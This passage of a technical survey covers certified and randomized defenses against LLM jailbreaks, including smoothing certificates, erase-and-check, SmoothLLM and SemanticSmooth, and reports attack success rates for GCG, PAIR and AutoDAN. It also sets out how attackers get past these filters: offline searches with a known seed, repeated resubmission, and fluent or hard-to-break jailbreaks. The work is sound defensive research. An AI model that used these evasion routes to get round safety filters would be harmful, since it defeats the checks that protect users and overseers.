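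An attacker who wants a harmful prompt to pass should make b(x) as low as possible, and the same prompt is the best choice against every threshold. So the defender gains nothing by drawing the threshold after the attacker has committed. If R is the share of errors under the best attack, and b_α is the fixed filter with threshold α, then

R(b) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(b_α) dα ≥ inf_α R(b_α)

The middle term is the average error of the fixed filters, and the last is the lowest error that any threshold allows. In any set of numbers, at least one is no higher than the average, so some fixed filter does at least about as well as the random one. In the example of two filters and a coin, the fixed replacement runs both filters and blocks a prompt if either flags it. Both of the attacker's tricks now fail every time, although the service has to run two filters instead of one and may block more harmless prompts.

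This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who proved that some random mixture beats any fixed classifier. However, their attacker is penalized for altering an input, as is the attacker in the password example, who had to guess more slowly to get a lower score. The theorem supporting fixed defenses assumes that alterations within the limit carry no penalty.

It also doesn't account for how much computation the fixed defense needs. Computing b(x) for a random choice among ten models requires running all ten, and for a filter that adds noise it requires classifying many noisy copies. The fixed replacement for such a filter is essentially randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold instead of a simple majority. If a defender can only train classifiers of a certain type, the best fixed classifier may not be of that type. The researchers treat repeated attempts as a separate problem.

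With more than two outcomes, randomness can help even against free alterations. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five equally likely points in a ring, each belonging to a different class. The attacker can make any point coincide with either neighbor. A fixed classifier must give each meeting place one label, so it can protect a point only by leaving both neighbors exposed. It can protect at most two of the five, for an error of 3/5. A random classifier can give each meeting place either neighbor's label with equal probability, so it classifies every point correctly half the time, for an error of 1/2. In more elaborate constructions, the gap between the two errors approaches 1/2. Refusing or complying is a two-way decision, so this exception probably matters less for a safety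 filter than for an image classifier.

The defender still has to compute b(x) without fresh randomness. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a random classifier's average output over all its noise is itself a fixed function, but computing it exactly would take endless draws. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, proved that a limited number of draws is enough. The defender draws t sets of noise once, before deployment, and takes a majority vote over the same t sets for every input. The theorem asks for

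t = (100 / η²) · log(|A| / δ)

where |A| is the number of alterations open to the attacker, δ is a small allowance for bad luck in the draws, and η is a margin. If the random classifier errs with a probability below 1/2 − η on an input, even under the worst alteration, then the fixed vote will almost certainly be right for that input under all alterations. The chance that the vote goes wrong for any one alteration falls exponentially as t grows, so t only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of alterations. Since the result covers every alteration at once, it holds even if the attacker knows the noise.

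The formula gives very large numbers for language models. If the attacker can add any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, then with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, t is about 2.2 million. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but even a tighter standard bound would require about 11,000 copies of every prompt.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested a fixed version of a defense that puts random filters in a network's first layer. They drew just 11 sets of filters, trained a separate network for each and had the networks vote. On CIFAR-10, under three attacks, this vote was between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a vote over 30 fresh draws with one trained network. The gain may come from having 11 trained networks instead of one. The attack suite AutoAttack, normally the strongest of the three, did the least damage to both versions, so all of these accuracies may be too high.

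### Reworded prompts and offline attacks

For a chatbot, a fixed seed protects only against exact repetition of a prompt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a hundred copies of one prompt, sent to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, amount to a single attempt, whereas varied prompts are new inputs. Changing one word shifts the model's probabilities, so an early token may differ even with the same seed. If each rewording had an independent chance r of being refused, T rewordings would all be refused with probability r^T, the same as if the attacker had submitted one prompt T times to a randomized model.

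Rewordings are probably not that independent, though some models come closer than others. In the paraphrase tests at temperature 0, Mistral often refused one wording and accepted a very similar one, while Qwen almost never did. Image models respond more consistently to small changes. Liu and Wei found that a diffusion model with fixed noise changed slightly different versions of a picture in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.93. For one picture under different noise, the correlation was 0.22. A fixed seed may therefore help an image classifier more than a chatbot, because a tiny change to an image usually doesn't change the classifier's result.

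Rounding differences on ordinary servers can also change a model's answer when a prompt is repeated exactly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reran 700 prompts unchanged on defended models that always picked the most likely token, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals. Half of the differing pairs matched for at least the first 448 characters, so many probably diverged only after the model had refused or begun to comply. A service could avoid the problem by storing its first decision on each prompt and reusing it.

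Determinism is a bigger weakness when the attacker can study the defense offline. An attacker who has a copy of the model and knows the seed can test prompts in private until one works, and that prompt will then work on the real system every time. If the defense instead draws fresh randomness for each attempt, the same search might find a prompt that works 60% of the time. The difference hardly matters to someone typing into a chatbot, who will get through within three tries 94% of the time. It matters more for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker may get only one chance.

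But a fixed seed can be kept secret. When Liu and Wei tuned an attack to one fixed seed and tested it on another, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 23.7% when the attacker had the right seed. The defender could compute a separate seed for each prompt from the prompt's text and a secret key. Repeating a prompt would then produce the same noise, although rewording it would still produce new noise. An attacker without the key couldn't work out the noise in advance.

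An attacker can probe a fixed filter for its threshold even if the seed is secret, and Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attacks that work only through queries. A secret seed offers no protection for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the attacker runs the model and chooses the seed.

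## How voting over noisy copies can prove a classifier robust

Testing a defense, whether fixed or random, only covers the attacks that somebody thought to try, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its limit. For a classifier g and an input x, it guarantees that

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ with dist(x, x′) ≤ R

Here dist measures how much two inputs differ, for instance by counting the words an attacker has changed, and R is the certified radius. The classifier might be a safety filter that sorts prompts into "refuse" and "comply". A certificate only guarantees that the result stays the same, even if it is wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which they can prove a given radius.

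Trying every x′ is infeasible because an attacker who may change any five tokens of a 100-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has more than 10^31 prompts to choose from. Randomized smoothing avoids this search by adding noise whose statistics are known exactly, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model works inside.

### Gaussian noise on images

Suppose randomized smoothing adds heavy random static to each copy of a photo before the vote. If an attacker's alteration is small compared with the static, the original and altered photos produce almost any given noisy copy with nearly the same probability, so their votes split in nearly the same way. If 95% of the copies of the original are labeled "cat", a small alteration can't bring that share below half.

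Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large the alteration can be. The static is Gaussian, meaning that the program shifts every pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve of width σ. If the top label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the majority can't change within the radius

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

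where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With only two labels this becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a majority of 60% gives a radius of 0.13, 90% gives 0.64 and 99% gives 1.16. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, applied to all the pixel values at once. A radius of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel white, or change 100 pixels by about a tenth of their range.

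The proof uses the worst case among all two-label classifiers that give "cat" a share p_A on noisy copies of the original image. When the attacker shifts the image by a distance s, the share falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, where it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). With σ = 0.5 and a 99% majority, a shift of 1 can lower the share to 63% but no further. The real classifier can't do worse than this, so "cat" keeps its majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

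More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize, even for a classifier trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, the version with σ = 0.25 got 67% of unaltered photos right and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. The best version at radius 3 used σ = 1. It got only 44% of unaltered photos right and had a certified accuracy of 12% at that radius.

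### Swapping words at random

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because words aren't numbers. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a defender could add noise there. However, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, point out that the noisy numbers may match no word, or may turn a sentence into nonsense. A radius measured in embeddings is also little help against an attacker who edits the text, because replacing a single word can move its embedding a long way. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, note that certificates of this kind typically don't cover even one real edit.

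Text therefore needs noise made of words. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give each word a list of up to 100 similar words and make each noisy copy by replacing every word with a random choice from its list. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the lists for the two words mostly overlap, so the copies look much the same as before. Let q be the share of one list that also appears in the other, taking the synonym with the least overlap. If the attacker may change R words, no vote share can move by more than

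1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

where the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. With three changes and overlaps of 0.9, this comes to 27%, so a two-way majority has to be above 77% for a certificate.

The classifier, which sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, had a certified accuracy of 87% even when the attacker could replace every word with a listed synonym. Without the defense, one known attack had cut the accuracy of the same type of classifier from 91% to 20%. The proof can cover changes to every word at once because of how Ye and colleagues built the lists. If a word belongs to a closed group of fewer than 100 synonyms, all the words in the group get the same list, so exchanging one for another makes no difference to the noisy copies.

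The proof holds only if the defender knows the attacker's synonym table, though. It doesn't cover misspellings or unlisted words, which a jailbreaker has no reason to avoid.

### Hiding words at random

Masking needs no synonym table. The defender keeps a few randomly chosen words and replaces the rest with a blank marker. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the certificate for images with hidden pixels. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted it to text under the name RanMASK.

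The proof is short. Take a prompt of L tokens, of which each copy keeps k, and let the attacker replace any d tokens. Imagine making copies of the original and the altered prompt side by side, keeping the same positions in both. If the kept positions miss all d replacements, the two copies are identical and get the same label. The chance of this is

ρ = C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

since C(L, k) counts all the ways to choose k positions and C(L − d, k) counts those that avoid the altered ones. Only the remaining share of copies, 1 − ρ, can change their vote. In the worst case they all leave the majority, so the majority is certain to survive if

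p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2

where p is its share on the original prompt. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 10 kept at random, the numbers are as follows.

| Tokens changed | Copies that miss every change | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 52.2% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 46.7% | more than 100% |

If the attacker changes seven tokens, more than half of the copies contain at least one changed token, so even a unanimous vote can't prove the classifier robust. Keeping fewer tokens would let the method certify more changes, but the classifier already has to judge the prompt from a tenth of its tokens. If the copies keep half of the tokens or more, the method can't certify even one change.

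How many words can be hidden depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues got their best results on short news articles, which a classifier sorted into four topics. With 90% of the words hidden, it still classified 91% of articles correctly, and more than half were certified against any change of five words. For film-review sentences, where the verdict may depend on one adjective, they could certify only against changes of two words, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92% to about 82%. The classifier did no better than guessing on these sentences when 90% of the words were hidden.

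These figures may be slightly too high. RanMASK shrinks the term 1 − ρ by a factor β because some of the copies that show an altered word were never in the majority. This reasoning is correct in principle, but the researchers estimated β for words in random positions. An attacker would pick the words that matter most, and copies that show those words are probably more likely than average to be in the majority. Setting β to 1, as Levine and Feizi did, is safe.

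### From a sample of votes to a proof

All of these formulas use the true majority share, which would take endless copies to measure. In practice the defender draws n copies, counts the votes and calculates a lower bound on the true share that is wrong with a probability of at most α. If all n copies agree, the bound is

α^(1/n)

because a lower true share would have produced a unanimous vote with a probability below α. With α = 0.001, the masking example needs about 80 unanimous copies to certify five changes and just over 300 to certify six. Some disagreement is tolerable with a larger sample. If 950 of 1,000 copies vote to refuse, the bound is about 92.5%, which is enough for five changes but not for six.

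Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to bound its share, also with α = 0.001. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photo on their hardware. The bound rises slowly as copies are added, so large radii require many copies. A radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 even when they all get the same label.

The leftover probability α is the chance that the defender draws an unrepresentative sample and announces a radius that is too large, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. If α is one in a thousand, a service that certified a million prompts could issue as many as a thousand false certificates, and it would have no way of telling which they were.

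Live use adds a second source of error, because the certificate describes an ideal vote over all possible copies, while the running system takes a much smaller sample. An attacker who stays within the radius can't overturn the ideal vote but may be able to push it down to 51%, where a vote over 100 copies often comes out wrong. Cohen and colleagues have the classifier abstain unless the sample is lopsided enough, which again limits the chance of a wrong label to α. On ordinary photos, their classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force many more abstentions, but a safety filter can treat an abstention as a refusal.

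Repeated attempts raise the chance of failure here too (the nag factor). If each attempt uses fresh noise and has at most a 0.1% chance of error (α = 0.001), the guarantee alone allows up to a 63% chance that someone gets through by resubmitting a borderline prompt 1,000 times.

### Added words and recent certificates

The masking proof compares two prompts position by position, so it covers replaced words but not added ones, which shift every later word. This is a serious limitation against jailbreaks, many of which add text to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues remove this limitation with random deletion. They delete each token with some probability and join the rest, so texts of different lengths can become identical. The certificate then covers insertions, deletions and replacements.

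The arithmetic is simplest for added tokens and a fixed deletion rate ψ. If the attacker inserts m tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability ψ^m, and what remains is an ordinary noisy copy of the original. A prompt that had a refusal share p therefore keeps a share of at least

ψ^m · p

When each noisy copy drops 90% of the tokens and every copy gets the same label, inserting up to six tokens cannot change the majority vote. GCG, an automatic jailbreak search, typically adds about 20. Guaranteeing the vote against that many would require deleting almost 97% of the tokens, which leaves about one in thirty.

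AdaptDel varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since a long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one. Huang and colleagues report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That amounts to roughly five extra edits, because with 50,000 possible tokens and a text of 200, allowing one more replacement multiplies the number of texts by a million or more. Also in 2025, *RobustMask* applied random masking to the models that rank search results.

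In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculated certificates for language models acting as safety detectors. Like Cohen and colleagues, they looked for the worst possible detector, but words have no flat boundary, so they ranked the possible noisy copies by how much likelier each is under the original prompt than under the attacked one. The worst detector labels copies "harmful" from the top of this ranking down, because the attack reduces their probability by the largest factor, until it reaches the share of "harmful" votes measured for the real detector. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most value into a bag of limited size.

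For GPT-4o with random token replacement, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens on plain harmful requests from the AdvBench set. When the attacker could only change tokens in a padded area at the end, Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41. These are real guarantees for large models, but the attacks in use change many more tokens than the certificates cover.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee against much longer additions without any randomness. Its method, erase-and-check, runs an existing safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the program blocks the prompt.

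Suppose an attacker takes a request that the filter would catch and adds up to d tokens of gibberish at the end. Whichever tokens the attacker chooses, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request, and the filter catches it. So the certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which anyone can measure without running an attack. On AdvBench it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the job and tested on 120 requests.

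Smoothing needs most of the copies to be classified correctly, whereas erase-and-check needs only one, because it rejects a prompt if any copy is flagged as harmful. It can use such a strict rule because its guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts disguised as harmless ones, since nobody gains by doing the reverse.

The system refused few harmless prompts, although such a strict rule normally causes many false refusals. With up to 20 tokens erased, it passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. The harmless prompts came from ChatGPT and were probably easier to tell from the AdvBench requests than real borderline questions would be.

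The difficulty is the number of versions to check, which depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, it grows like this:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10^20 |

When adversarial tokens could be scattered through the prompt, the fast DistilBERT version of erase-and-check took a third of a second per prompt to erase up to two tokens, and 28 seconds to erase up to six. To save time, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random selection of the shortened prompts. With 30% of them, the filter still caught more than 90% of harmful requests with GCG suffixes tuned against it. But the guarantee no longer holds, because the random selection may leave out the version with exactly the adversarial tokens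 erased.

### A framework from 2026

In February 2026, Cheng, Yang and colleagues reported much larger certificates for a language model in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defense masks all but a random share of the tokens in the user's message, and never masks the system prompt or the formatting around the message. Masked tokens stay in place so that the positions of the others don't shift, but the model can't attend to them. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on partly masked prompts so that it would learn to recognize a harmful request from fragments. To certify a prompt, they took a vote over 100,000 masked versions, with α = 0.001.

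With 70% of the user's tokens kept, GCG's success rate reportedly fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. The average certified radius was 14.6 tokens. In separate tests, the median radius was 8 tokens with 70% kept and 28 tokens with 10% kept.

The radii don't follow from the proof. With ρ again the chance that a copy misses every altered token, the printed theorem asks for

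p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

but the last line of its own proof arrives at

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ

The second condition is the correct one, and with two outcomes it is the same as the masking rule derived above. The two conditions differ greatly. If a copy keeps 70% of the tokens, it has only a 30% chance of leaving out a single altered token, so the correct condition would require a majority above 120%, which is impossible. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model that behaves normally until it sees one particular trigger token. If an attacker inserts that token, 70% of the copies will keep it, and a unanimous vote to refuse becomes a 70% vote to comply.

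By the correct rule, the recommended setting certifies nothing. Keeping 10% of a 100-token prompt would certify at most six changes, but at that setting the model scored 34% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. The printed rule can't explain the reported average either, because with 100,000 samples the lower bound on the majority's share can't exceed 99.993%. When 70% of the tokens are kept, that bound allows at most seven edits, however long the prompt is.

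The measured drop in GCG's success doesn't depend on the theorem and may well be real, but the tests used standard attack methods, with no mention of adapting them to the masking. The framework also assumes that the attacker can't change the system prompt or the formatting. The attacker it describes can insert and delete text as well as replace it, but the proof covers only replacements.

### Prompts written from scratch

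Every certificate described here covers only inputs close to some reference input. That makes sense for images, where the attacker wants a photo that still looks like a cat to people, but a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the plain request. A two-page story in which a character explains how to make a poison may share hardly any tokens with the plain request, so no certificate for that request covers the story. Erase-and-check doesn't help either, unless deleting a few tokens from the story happens to leave something the filter flags.

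The service could instead certify the prompt it receives. But if most noisy copies of the story get the label "comply", the vote labels the story "comply" too, and the certificate only proves that small edits wouldn't change that wrong label.

A much larger radius would be undesirable anyway, because a few added words can change the right answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, which can turn a harmful request into a reasonable one. That instruction easily fits into 20 tokens, so a detector certified to give the same label across all 20-token additions would have to mislabel either the original request or the new one. Erase-and-check would mislabel the new one, because it would block both.

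To guarantee anything about prompts written from scratch, a defender has to assume something about how the attack behaves rather than how large it is. SmoothLLM, a smoothing method for chatbots, makes such an assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) points out that SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for jailbreaks that stop working once a certain number of their characters change.

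## Smoothing for chatbots

Votes are easy to count when every result is "refuse" or "comply", but a chatbot usually writes a different text each time it answers the same prompt. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used a judge to sort each answer into one of two classes so that the votes could be counted. They designed the defense to exploit a weakness in GCG, whose gibberish strings often stop working when a few characters change.

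### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM wraps around an existing model, which needs no retraining.

1. The program copies the user's prompt n times, typically ten.
2. In each copy, it alters a share q of the characters at random.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. The judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, that side wins the vote. A tie goes to the safe side.
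6. The user gets one answer, picked at random from the winning side.

The program can swap scattered characters for random ones, insert extra characters, or overwrite one continuous patch. It alters the whole prompt because an attack string, if there is one, could be anywhere.

The vote in the last step is between refusing and complying. For GCG, Robey and colleagues counted any answer as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". By that rule, even a soup recipe is a jailbreak. The program therefore gives the user a jailbroken answer whenever most of the answers are jailbroken, because otherwise users would not get answers to harmless requests either.

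### The original results

Without a defense, GCG jailbroke Vicuna 13B on 98% of requests and Llama 2 7B on 51%. Both are open models from 2023. Swapping characters in more than six copies of the prompt cut both rates to below 1%. Even two copies with 10% of the characters swapped cut them to 14% and 3%. A tie counts as safe, so with two copies the jailbreak has to work on both.

Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes a persuasive prompt in ordinary English, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. They made ten copies of each prompt and altered 5% of the characters in each copy.

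| Target | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

A perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG and doesn't need ten answers per prompt. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, whose average success rate was 21% with SmoothLLM and 36% with the filter. The paper's headline chart shows the best result for each model from a range of settings, so SmoothLLM looks somewhat better there than in this table.

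The adaptive test was fairly weak. GCG uses gradients to decide which tokens to change, but it can't compute gradients through random character edits, which may change the number of tokens. Robey and colleagues therefore tuned suffixes against a stand-in that replaces random tokens and averages the error. These suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. However, this method is a version of the averaging attack, which also made some weak image defenses look strong.

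SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful, because even harmless users get answers to garbled prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two choices per question, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters overwritten, a loss of about a quarter of its margin over guessing. On OpenBookQA, which has four choices per question, the score fell from 33.8% to 25.6%, almost the same as guessing. More noise can also raise the measured success rate of attacks. With 20% of the characters altered, models often replied that the question made no sense, and the judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrase.

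Robey and colleagues tried to fix this with a stricter vote, in which the safe side wins if at least one of the ten answers is safe. The model then answers the user's original prompt instead of a garbled copy. They report that this fully restored the model's score on an instruction-following test, with about the same protection. But the printed rule is to answer the original prompt when the safe side wins. A fragile jailbreak makes the safe side win, so the model would receive the jailbreak intact. Presumably, the model in the experiments answered the original prompt only when it had complied with every copy. The strict vote should also cause more false refusals, which a test made up of harmless instructions would probably miss.

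### A guarantee for fragile attacks

Robey and colleagues also worked out how often the vote should stop an attack, assuming the attack is fragile. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change and works whenever fewer do.

Suppose a prompt has L characters, of which s are the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps c characters in each copy. The chance that one copy gets a safe answer is the chance that at least k of the swaps land in the suffix:

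a = Σ C(s, i) · C(L − s, c − i) / C(L, c), summed from i = k to the smaller of c and s

Each term counts the ways to put i swaps in the suffix and the rest elsewhere. The chance that the vote is safe comes from the same sum as for a vote over resampled answers, with a in place of r and ties counted as safe.

The formula for a, which follows *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, leaves out a small correction for swaps that draw the same character again. The SmoothLLM paper prints C(c, i) where C(s, i) belongs. With C(c, i), a would be below 0.01% for every k in the example below. Robey and colleagues report high probabilities, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

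Take a prompt of 200 characters with a 100-character suffix. SmoothLLM makes ten copies and swaps 20 characters in each.

| Changes needed to break the jailbreak (k) | One copy is safe | The vote is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | more than 99.99% |
| 8 | 88% | 99.96% |
| 10 | 59% | 82% |
| 12 | 24% | 7% |
| 15 | 1.6% | less than 0.0001% |

The jailbreak almost never survives when k = 5 and almost always survives when k = 15. At k = 15, voting makes the defense weaker than using a single altered copy, which would be safe 1.6% of the time. The turning point is near k = 10 because, on average, ten of the 20 swaps land in the suffix.

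Swapping more characters in each copy can help against a jailbreak with k = 15, though making more copies can't. With 40 swaps per copy, about 97% of copies would be safe, but one character in five would be scrambled. At that level of noise, models started replying that the question made no sense.

### Certificates and conditional guarantees

This guarantee is conditional, so it is weaker than a certificate. A masking certificate assumes only a limit on how many tokens the attacker changes, and the defender can calculate it from the original prompt before any attack. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on k, a property of the attack. The defender can measure k for known jailbreaks but not for future ones, and an attacker who knows about the defense has an incentive to look for a jailbreak with a large k.

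In return, the conditional guarantee can cover a whole GCG suffix, which is too long for a masking certificate.

The definition of k-unstable is also too strict. Real jailbreaks don't stop working at an exact number of changes, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the definition with one that allows some altered copies to succeed. The assumption may not fit plain-language jailbreaks at all. If the whole prompt is the attack, there may be no small part that noise can break. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) points out that the guarantee then doesn't apply, and the user gets only the protection the underlying model offers.

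### Rewriting instead of noise

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger loss of usefulness than earlier tests had shown. The team, including all four SmoothLLM researchers, used InstructionFollow, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit requirements such as writing only in lower case. SmoothLLM's character swaps lowered Vicuna's score from 46.8% to 18.7% and Llama 2's from 44.7% to 14.3%.

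Their own defense, SemanticSmooth, has the model rewrite each copy of the prompt instead of scrambling it. There are seven kinds of rewriting:

- correcting the spelling
- putting the verbs in the past tense
- replacing words with synonyms
- translating into French
- summarizing
- paraphrasing
- reformatting the text as a structured document

The judging and voting work as in SmoothLLM, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

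Different rewrites suit different prompts. Spelling correction damages GCG's gibberish but leaves a fluent PAIR prompt almost unchanged, while a summary may remove the fictional story that a PAIR prompt relies on. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the type of rewrite for each prompt, rewarding it when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly.

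They tested the defense on 50 harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks created against undefended models. AutoDAN improves handwritten jailbreaks by a process modeled on evolution. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the percentage without the defense, then with it.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
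|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 100 → 2 | 100 → 20 | 100 → 26 | 46.8 → 44.2 | 86.9 → 84.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92 → 0 | 86 → 24 | 76 → 0 | 44.7 → 31.1 | 90.4 → 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | not reported | 92 → 28 | 58 → 0 | 60.8 → 58.7 | 92.7 → 90.3 |

Most of the protection seems to come from summarizing. When the model summarized every copy, the three attacks succeeded against Vicuna 4%, 28% and 28% of the time, but the InstructionFollow score fell to 29.1%. The network avoids most of this loss by using summaries and reformatting mainly for attacks, and light edits for ordinary prompts, so it works partly as an attack detector. Its training examples came from GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow, so the results on AutoDAN and AlpacaEval are better evidence that it would work on unfamiliar prompts.

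SemanticSmooth did less well when PAIR and AutoDAN could work directly against the defended model. Both attacks still often succeeded on Vicuna, where the defense cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. On Llama 2, PAIR's rate fell from 16% to 2% and AutoDAN's from 36% to 18%. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's rate fell from 52% to 20%. SmoothLLM with character swaps did worse than SemanticSmooth in all five tests.

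Paraphrasing also showed that GCG's gibberish isn't entirely meaningless. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the results contained a recognizable trick, such as asking for the answer as computer code or a poem. People who saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet paraphrasing alone cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 12%, so the attack probably depends more on its exact characters than on the trick behind them.

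The published versions of both papers, from 2025, make more modest claims. The preprints called each defense state of the art, but Robey and colleagues now claim "improved robustness" and Ji and colleagues claim "strong robustness".

### Noise in the embeddings

Another way to preserve a prompt's meaning is to add noise to its embeddings instead of its text. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) make ten copies of the user's message with noisy embeddings. The model chooses the next token of the answer for each copy, and the majority choice is added to all ten. After 20 tokens the voting stops and the model continues the answer using the original prompt. By then the answer has usually settled into refusal or compliance.

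The method needs no judge or rewriting model, either of which would need its own protection from attacks. On Vicuna 13B it cut GCG's success from 94% to 9%, about the same as SmoothLLM's 7%. It did much less damage to the answers, lowering the AlpacaEval score from 61.5% to 57.7%, while with SmoothLLM it fell to 27.8%. The method was less effective against PAIR, whose success fell from 84% to 50% with light noise. Heavier noise reduced it to 30% but also lowered the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed, from 47% to 27.5%. All of these attacks were ready-made prompts, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an adaptive attacker.

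### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines noise with rewriting. The program alters random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then has a language model repair the copy using one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites. The defended model answers the repaired copies, a judge sorts the answers into refusals and compliance, and the program takes a vote. If compliance wins, the model answers the original prompt. Harmless users therefore get an answer to the question they asked, but a jailbreak that wins the vote also reaches the model unaltered.

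Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't undo the disruption, because the noise affects only a few words while the rewrite rephrases the whole prompt. In their examples, the rewritten prompts are indeed worded quite differently from the originals.

The tests covered four models and three attacks, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The results below are for Vicuna and Qwen2.5, which each have about 7 billion parameters. SemanticSmooth and the new method both used a trained network to choose the rewrites.

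| Test | No defense | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 95.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 98% | 52% | 22% | 20% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 52% | 44% | 38% |
| Vicuna, InstructionFollow | 38.1% | 19.8% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | 19.4% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, PAIR | 32% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 53% | 46% | 38% |
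| Qwen2.5, InstructionFollow | 61.6% | 31.3% | 56.2% | 58.0% |

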